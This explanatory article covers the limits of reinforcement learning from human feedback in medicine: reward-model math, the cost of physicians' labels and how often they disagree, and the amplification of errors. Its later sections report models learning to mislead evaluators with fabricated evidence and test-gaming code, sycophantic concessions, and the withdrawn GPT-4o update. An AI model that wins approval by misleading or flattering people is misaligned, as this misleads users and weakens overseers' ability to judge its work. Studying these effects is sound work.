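# Limits of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Fast-Changing Expert Fields

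## How human preferences train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. In its usual form, people read two answers from a language model to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before releasing it in late 2022, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have used RLHF on their models.

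Reinforcement learning from human feedback suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define. No one has a formula for a helpful reply to a worried parent, but a reader can often say which of two replies is better. The quality of the trained model therefore depends on the judgment of the readers who compare the replies. In a field such as medicine, few people are qualified to judge an answer, and the right answer may change within a few years.

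### Origins

RLHF took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors with no special expertise pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. No task needed more than about five hours of human time, and the backflip needed about one. Conditions for human judgement were close to ideal because anyone can see which clip looks more like a backflip, and the answer will be the same in ten years.

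Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with a team of about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure.

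### From two answers to a score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether long-term antibiotics would prevent a child's repeated urinary infections. The model can produce more than one reply:

- Answer A: long-term antibiotics may help a little, and they raise the risk that bacteria become resistant.
- Answer B: the evidence is insufficient to say whether they help.

Both answers are calm and plausible, and a doctor might give either. We can leave open for now which one deserves the higher score, because medical opinion on it has changed.

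The laboratory first trains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It then fine-tunes the network on example answers so that it answers a question rather than continuing it with more questions, as the raw network might. Fine-tuning InstructGPT in this way used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the laboratory samples two answers to the same prompt from the model and shows them to an evaluator, who picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. To speed up the work, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

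A preference label records which of two answers a person chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The next step turns labels into numbers. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, reads a question and an answer and returns a single score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests:

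P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Read backwards, the formula converts a preference rate into a gap in scores. If 70 out of 100 evaluators choose answer A, then

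r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

and if 90 choose it the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Training finds these gaps by adjusting the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one and large when it scores far lower. With a 70:30 split and a gap of d, the average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the predicted preference, σ(d), equals the observed 0.7. The reward model learns which features of the text go with winning and applies them to answers that no person has compared, so training does not require a hundred people for every pair.

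A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction, so no particular score means "true" or "safe". The model's accuracy is also limited by how consistently people judge answers. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models in the same project predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

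### From the score to a new policy

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. It receives a new prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of human evaluators.

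The policy does not chase the score alone. Its objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the question, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The first term is the expected reward over the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

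This penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy will find odd answers that receive high scores they don't deserve, and early experiments that omitted it often ended in nonsensical text. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

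π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can compute that sum for real language, so laboratories approximate the optimum by sampling answers and adjusting the model.

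For the parent's question, suppose that the starting model gives A and B equally often. With a score gap of 0.85 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.85), about 2.3, so the policy gives A seven times for every three times it gives B, which matches the split among the evaluators. A smaller β pushes the odds further towards A and amplifies the effect of any error in the scores. The formula also implies that training reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer it almost never produces needs a very high score to appear at all.

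Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to simplify training. Solving it for r expresses an answer's score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and the hard-to-compute term Z cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Direct preference optimization can therefore train the policy on preference labels in one step, without a separate reward model. The labels still come from the same evaluators, so any faults in them carry over to the policy.

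### RLHF among other methods in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow next-word prediction. Lambert divides this later training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference training by RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs a test. In this scheme, RLHF mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to specify, while verifiable rewards drive progress in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubric rewards, where an AI grader checks the answer against written criteria and combines the results into a score.

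Some developers of large models now train separate specialists for different domains and merge them by distillation, in which one student model learns from several teachers. Lambert counts nine such specialists used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Human preferences remain in use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

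The parent's question can't be split into matters of fact for verifiable rewards and matters of tone for RLHF. While experts dispute the evidence, there is no answer key to check a response against, and an evaluator who picks between A and B is deciding a medical question, whatever the instructions say about style. Those instructions also matter. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

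### What the method asks of its evaluators

The formulas contain no term for whether an answer is true. The score depends on evaluators' judgements, so a high score indicates a good answer only if the evaluators can tell which answer is better, there are enough of them to cover the questions that matter, and their judgements remain correct for as long as the model relies on them.

A failure of RLHF is more serious if better practice could not repair it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's known problems on this basis. It calls a problem tractable if developers could address it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if it is so severe that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Until a fundamental problem is overcome, developers must avoid RLHF or compensate with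 other safeguards. Mistakes by tired or hurried evaluators count as tractable, even though no one will ever eliminate them. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp.

Casper and colleagues consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks a fundamental problem. People give poor feedback on such tasks even with full information and plenty of time. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be misled, and since the reward model learns from their approval, training rewards the policy for anything that wins approval, including a confident tone. To choose well between A and B, an evaluator has to know the trials of preventive antibiotics and how far to trust them. An evaluator without that knowledge may still choose, perhaps because A sounds better informed or B sounds more careful,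 and the label will look the same as an expert's.

Adding evaluators helps with only some of these mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random. Random errors like these cancel out over many labels, but systematic errors, which evaluators tend to make in the same direction, do not. If 70 of 100 evaluators prefer A because they share a misconception, the reward gap is still 0.85.

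Comparisons can also fail when an answer's value is easy to overlook. Casper and colleagues imagine one option that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they miss its merit. Evaluators value the second option at 4 on average, yet it loses 60% of comparisons with the first. The same would happen to a medical answer with a warning that only some readers recognise as important.

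Casper and colleagues see a trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback that no budget can remove, and they class it as a fundamental problem. Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with specialists in mathematics or coding booked weeks ahead. Christiano and colleagues could hire almost anyone to give feedback, but judging medical answers requires doctors, whose time is expensive and who often disagree. Disagreement is common even on general tasks, where three early projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. Standard RLHF treats these differences as noise and follows the majority, which works poorly if the minority disagrees because it has read a newer trial.

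The third condition is easy to miss because the reward r(x, y) depends on a question and an answer but not on a date. That does no harm when evaluators judge backflips. In medicine, a new trial or guideline can make a label stale, meaning that it was right when the evaluator gave it but has since become wrong, and the reward model keeps rewarding the old answer. Casper and colleagues describe a related problem, that people's preferences change over time, but here the evaluator's values may stay fixed while the facts change. By their test, the problem looks tractable because a laboratory can always collect new labels, though each round needs the same scarce doctors.

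Research on the first condition is called scalable oversight. Casper and colleagues define it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. In practice, the term covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge reliably unaided. In the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, reduced it to a yes-or-no question without an answer key, such as whether one response is better than another. Leike said that paid evaluators could usually answer such questions at the time, but that eventually they would not be able to. Most proposals involve training AI systems to help people judge answers, on the premise that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. That premise is doubtful for the parent's question, because an evaluator who wants to check either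 answer properly has to go through much the same evidence as someone writing one from scratch.

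## What doctors' labels cost and how often doctors disagree

Public collections of preference labels include many medical questions, but most of the labels come from ordinary chatbot users. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to judge the answers to such questions again. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out 7,034 questions that called for medical knowledge from a set of 103,575, each with two answers. Three physicians then independently chose the better answer to each question.

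All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. When three doctors are unanimous, every pair of them agrees; when they split two to one, only one pair in three does. The chance that any two of the doctors agree is therefore

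0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3 ≈ 0.70

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of their comparisons. The doctors judged different material, but their training evidently did not make them agree more often than the non-specialist contractors did.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time, and three will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Researchers correct for luck with a statistic called kappa:

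κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With p_o = 0.70 and p_e = 0.5, kappa is 0.40, so the doctors' agreement was 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa between the doctors and the original users is only 0.20 to 0.28. Users' labels are therefore a poor substitute for doctors' labels, although the doctors also disagreed with each other 30% of the time.

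Lyu and colleagues report a somewhat higher kappa of 0.47, which does not quite fit their other figures. It would require a chance agreement of about 44%, but people choosing between two answers normally agree by chance at least half the time. A third option, such as a tie, would lower the chance rate, but they describe none. Either value is conventionally considered moderate agreement.

### The price of a doctor's judgement

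The physicians in ClinAlign worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is $2.16 and 5.4 minutes per pair of answers. Physicians also corrected a list of grading criteria for every question, and the hours appear to include that work. Each pair needed at least three votes, a review of the criteria and an audit by another physician, which leaves about a minute for each task. A doctor can read two answers and form an impression in a minute, but can't check the trials behind the parent's question about preventive antibiotics.

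American doctors cost much more. *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, an open advertisement from the recruiting company Mercor, offers licensed and board-certified physicians $115 to $150 an hour to write cases and grade AI answers. Some specialists can earn more. Mercor's *Interventional Radiologist* lists $180 to $400, although Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* offers $120. *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI*, from the physician careers site Mozibox, gives an average of $180 across 34 jobs that doctors reported in 2025 and 2026, with rates from $50 to $420. That sample is small and self-selected.

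At $150 an hour, the same 632 hours would cost about $95,000, or $13.50 per pair. A large laboratory can easily afford that, since Lambert puts even a small contract for preference data at about $500,000. But if each of the three votes took ten minutes, a pair would cost $75, and 7,034 pairs would cost about $530,000. At that rate, labeling one pair for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $2.5 million.

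Writing test material takes far longer than choosing between two answers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for grading an answer. Doctors spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and other doctors spent another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it, for a total of roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The project cost about 1.6 million yuan, or little more than 40 yuan (roughly $6) an hour. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost more than $5 million.

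The number of available doctors is harder to find. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts Mercor's pool at more than 300,000 professionals, with over 30,000 working in a given week. Neither figure shows how many are doctors. AI labs also compete with hospitals for doctors' hours, and a physician quoted by Mozibox thinks most of the doctors involved could earn more from extra shifts.

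Individual projects give a better idea of how many doctors developers manage to recruit. Lyu and colleagues recruited 111 physicians, most often surgeons and specialists in internal medicine. OpenAI recruited 262 for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations released in 2025 with physicians' criteria for grading the answers. HealthBench covers 26 specialties, so an even spread would give about ten doctors in each. Perhaps one or two of those would know the research on urinary infections in children well enough to judge the parent's question without looking it up.

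### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tested whether a few harsh or careless doctors caused most of the disagreement. If so, a laboratory could reduce it by choosing its evaluators better. They used 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a physician thought an answer met a particular criterion. When physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

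The analysis codes each judgement as 1 or 0 and divides the variance of these labels by source. The physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variance and the criterion explains 15.8%. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so selecting doctors more carefully would have done little to reduce disagreement.

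The 81.8% includes both disagreement between doctors and differences in answer quality that every doctor can see, because the statistical model has no term for the individual answer. The two can be roughly separated. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a pair of graders is half the rate at which they differ. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement between doctors makes up around 60% of the variance, and hardly any of it arises because some doctors are stricter than others.

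The disagreement depends on the details of each case. Doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between, though this is partly because quality was measured by the same votes. This is awkward for RLHF, which often compares two answers of similar quality from the same model. Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict the splits well from the wording or length of the text, so a laboratory can't easily find the contested cases in advance and send only those to extra doctors.

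In a separate exercise, physicians sorted some of HealthBench's questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that more detail from the patient would not resolve it, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

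Real medical uncertainty did not divide the doctors, possibly because they were grading answers against criteria. Doctors can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they disagree about the underlying evidence. Preference labels don't give them this way to agree, because an evaluator has to choose between answers A and B to the parent's question. The finding may therefore not apply to ordinary RLHF.

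The parent's question also leaves out the child's age, the number of infections and whether the child has an abnormality of the urinary tract. One doctor may picture a healthy six-year-old, and another a baby whose urine flows back towards the kidneys. They could then choose different answers without disagreeing about any trial. Asking the parent for these details, or adding them before evaluators see the question, would take little effort and remove this source of disagreement.

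The doctors in ClinConsensus also disagreed mostly over details. Two separate groups graded the same answers, which 11 AI models had written for 250 cases. Each group made 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The first group had 90 doctors, 80 of them still in specialist training, and the second had 45 doctors who were more senior. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages one score for "met" decisions and another for "not met" decisions. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for chance agreement when half the criteria are met. Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 across the models and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837.

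Both groups marked about half the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 77%. HealthBench's raw agreement is almost the same, at 77.5%, but more of it could be due to chance. Its physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two graders who did so at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.37 for HealthBench and about 0.54 for ClinConsensus. Senior checkers reviewed some of the Chinese labels, which may account for part of the difference.

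In one of the Chinese cases, a patient with long-standing diabetes reported chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting. The two groups agreed closely about an answer from Grok 4.1 Fast, with a macro-F1 of 0.921. When they applied the same criteria to an answer from Claude Opus 4.6, macro-F1 was 0.253, and they gave opposite verdicts on most criteria. They disagreed more about the Claude answer because, though broadly sensible, it left several instructions implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, and the doctors differed on whether general advice satisfied a specific criterion.

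### What a majority vote can repair

Lyu and colleagues settled their split decisions by majority vote. Suppose one answer really is better and each of three doctors independently picks it 80% of the time. The probability that all three pick it is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. A majority of three is therefore right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five would be right 94.2% of the time.

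These assumptions fit the ClinAlign figures fairly well. They predict that three doctors will be unanimous in 52% of cases, including the rare ones where all three are wrong, and that any two will agree in 68%. The observed figures are 55% and 70%.

A less encouraging set of assumptions fits even better. Suppose doctors always recognise the better answer in 40% of pairs and can only guess in the other 60%. They would be unanimous in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of cases, and any two would agree in 70%. Each doctor would be right 70% of the time, and so would the majority, because a majority of guesses is no more likely to be right than a single guess. Agreement rates can't show which set of assumptions is correct, so they don't show how much the votes improved the labels.

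Voting corrects a doctor's error only when the other two get the same question right, so it can't remove systematic errors, such as errors from an outdated rule that all three learned. If each doctor is still right 80% of the time, but half of the errors are shared because every doctor holds the same false belief on 10% of questions, a majority of three is right 87% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. Shared errors also raise kappa, because doctors who are wrong together count as agreeing.

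### Consensus or a range of opinion

A majority vote discards information that a reward model could use. When a reward model is trained on all three labels from a two-to-one split, the Bradley-Terry formula moves it towards predicting a two-thirds preference for the majority's choice, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. With only the majority label, the pair looks the same as a unanimous one, and training pushes the two scores as far apart as it can. Of the 7,034 pairs in ClinAlign, about 3,150 had a dissenting vote that the consensus label omits.

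In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue that such dissent can reflect legitimate differences in professional judgement and is worth preserving. They tried to make a language model reproduce the scores nine technology experts had given business proposals. Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%, so there was no single expert standard for it to learn.

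Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, then edited a model's parameters to build these in. Adding the criteria reduced accuracy for seven of the nine experts, compared with using only their professional backgrounds. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or they may have rationalised their choices when they wrote the descriptions after scoring. Lin and colleagues suggest that models should represent a range of expert views and express uncertainty, instead of imitating one supposedly correct expert.

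The case for preserving dissent is weaker in medicine than in business. Two investors can reasonably give different weight to originality, but whether long-term antibiotics reduce a child's risk of infection is a question of fact. If a doctor gets it wrong after misreading a trial, that answer isn't a minority view worth preserving. Still, the parent's question is partly about values, because doctors who agree on the size of the benefit may disagree on whether it justifies more resistant bacteria.

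Some disagreement arises because individual experts don't judge the same case consistently. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The sample may have been tiny, since every percentage they report for this test is a multiple of 12.5%. Borgohain and Mariathas cite better evidence from medicine. Pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so no one can say how much of the disagreement there would remain if each doctor were consistent. Averaging more doctors' grades would reduce the noise from inconsistency but would not remove lasting differences of opinion.

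More precise instructions can help doctors agree. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.88 among physicians who checked answers against detailed criteria. This measure gives partial credit for near-agreement, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. Criteria alone can't explain the result, because HealthBench's physicians also used them and agreed much less. Even if doctors agreed perfectly that an answer meets a criterion, the criterion could still be medically unsound.

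The most sensible course is to keep every vote, along with the doctor's specialty and reasons, and to seek consensus only where discussion can correct a mistake or fill a gap in the question. Storing the votes costs almost nothing compared with the doctors' time, and it lets developers check later whether a dissenter was careless or knew something the majority did not.

Preserving the votes does not by itself give the parent a better answer. A policy that reproduces a two-to-one split gives A to some parents and B to others, without telling either group that doctors disagree. It could instead explain the disagreement and ask about the child's history, but evaluators can reward that third answer only if it is one of their options.

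## When evaluators reward answers that are wrong

Random disagreement among doctors weakens the signal in their preference labels. But when doctors tend to make the same mistake, training reinforces it, because the reward model can't distinguish their labels from correct ones.

Suppose the parent mentions that a friend's child took antibiotics for a year and never had another infection. One reply says that the benefit is uncertain and that the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. The other is warm and fluent, and promises that the drugs will stop the infections at no risk. The second reply is wrong however well the drugs work, because resistance is a risk either way. If evaluators split evenly, the reward model learns a score gap of zero and training has no reason to favour either reply. If 55% prefer the wrong one, the gap in its favour is

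ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

If the policy started out giving both replies equally often, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong reply by

exp(0.20 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4

The policy now gives the wrong reply 88% of the time, although barely more than half of the evaluators preferred it. If 55% had preferred the right reply, the same calculation would have made the policy favour it instead, which is how RLHF can produce good behaviour from noisy labels.

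Adding evaluators makes the judgments less accurate here. Each evaluator is right 45% of the time. By the same formula that showed a panel of good doctors to be more accurate than one doctor, a majority vote of three evaluators is right only 42.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 16% of the time. If the laboratory trained on the majority choices of three-person panels, the score gap would grow to 0.30 and the odds to about 20 to 1.

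The damage also depends on how often the model made the mistake before RLHF. If it gave the wrong reply 1% of the time, the original gap of 0.20 would raise that to 7%, not 88%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. For any unwanted behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change in its frequency is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

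Here p is the behaviour's starting frequency, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, so training does the most harm at intermediate values of p. Because of the exponential, a few wrong answers with very high scores can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if wrong answers score lower on average. The proof assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, which real training does not have.

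### An experiment on misleading answers, and its failed replication

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average). Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

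Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train two versions of the reading model. One was trained against a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments on the same task. The other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

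Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
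|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on a two-way choice. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

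After RLHF, the reading model's replies contained more plausible made-up evidence and no longer argued for both options at once. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read and more likely to pass the kind of tests that evaluators write. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

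As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The reading result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

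They then supplied the full story, switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward model, and not the human study. The programming result holds up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the design, saying that cutting long texts is common in training software and that they withheld the story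 from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check long documents.

The experiment is therefore more informative about what happens when a reward model isn't given the facts that decide the answer, and so can reward only how the argument sounds. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Medical preference labeling is uncomfortably similar to the experiment. The reward model is given the parent's question and a reply, but not the trials of preventive antibiotics, and a doctor who spends a minute on the comparison doesn't see them either. Both may have some knowledge of the medical literature, an advantage the reward model in the reading task lacked. Giving evaluators and reward models the relevant evidence would be an obvious precaution.

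*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher approval alongside less reliable language. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Sycophancy

Evaluators may also reward an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval this way sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

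To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 preference labels from Anthropic's public data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how much each feature influenced the evaluators' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer evaluators chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

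The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because they had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model.

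Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain their errors. They lacked the expertise to reject a well-written falsehood, and a doctor judging answers outside their specialty could be misled in the same way.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so RLHF is not the only source of sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers even reduced some forms of it. Shapira and colleagues also found mixed results with public reward models. They used questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each question they scored 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting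 high-scoring answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT for this reason. It finished releasing the update, a new version of the GPT-4o model, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

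The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured approval, as did the reward that had helped cause the problem.

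Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, since people tend to favour replies that match what they already believe. A parent convinced that antibiotics cured a friend's child might well approve the reply that promises a cure. If the conjecture is right, having doctors rate the answers to patients' questions removes one source of bias, even if the doctors make errors of their own.

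#### Later measurements

More recent work suggests that evaluators favor agreement less than Sharma and colleagues' results might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They classified the claims in three public collections of preference labels by whether they deserved agreement, then compared how strongly the winning and losing answers endorsed them. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. The most common result in all three was a tie.

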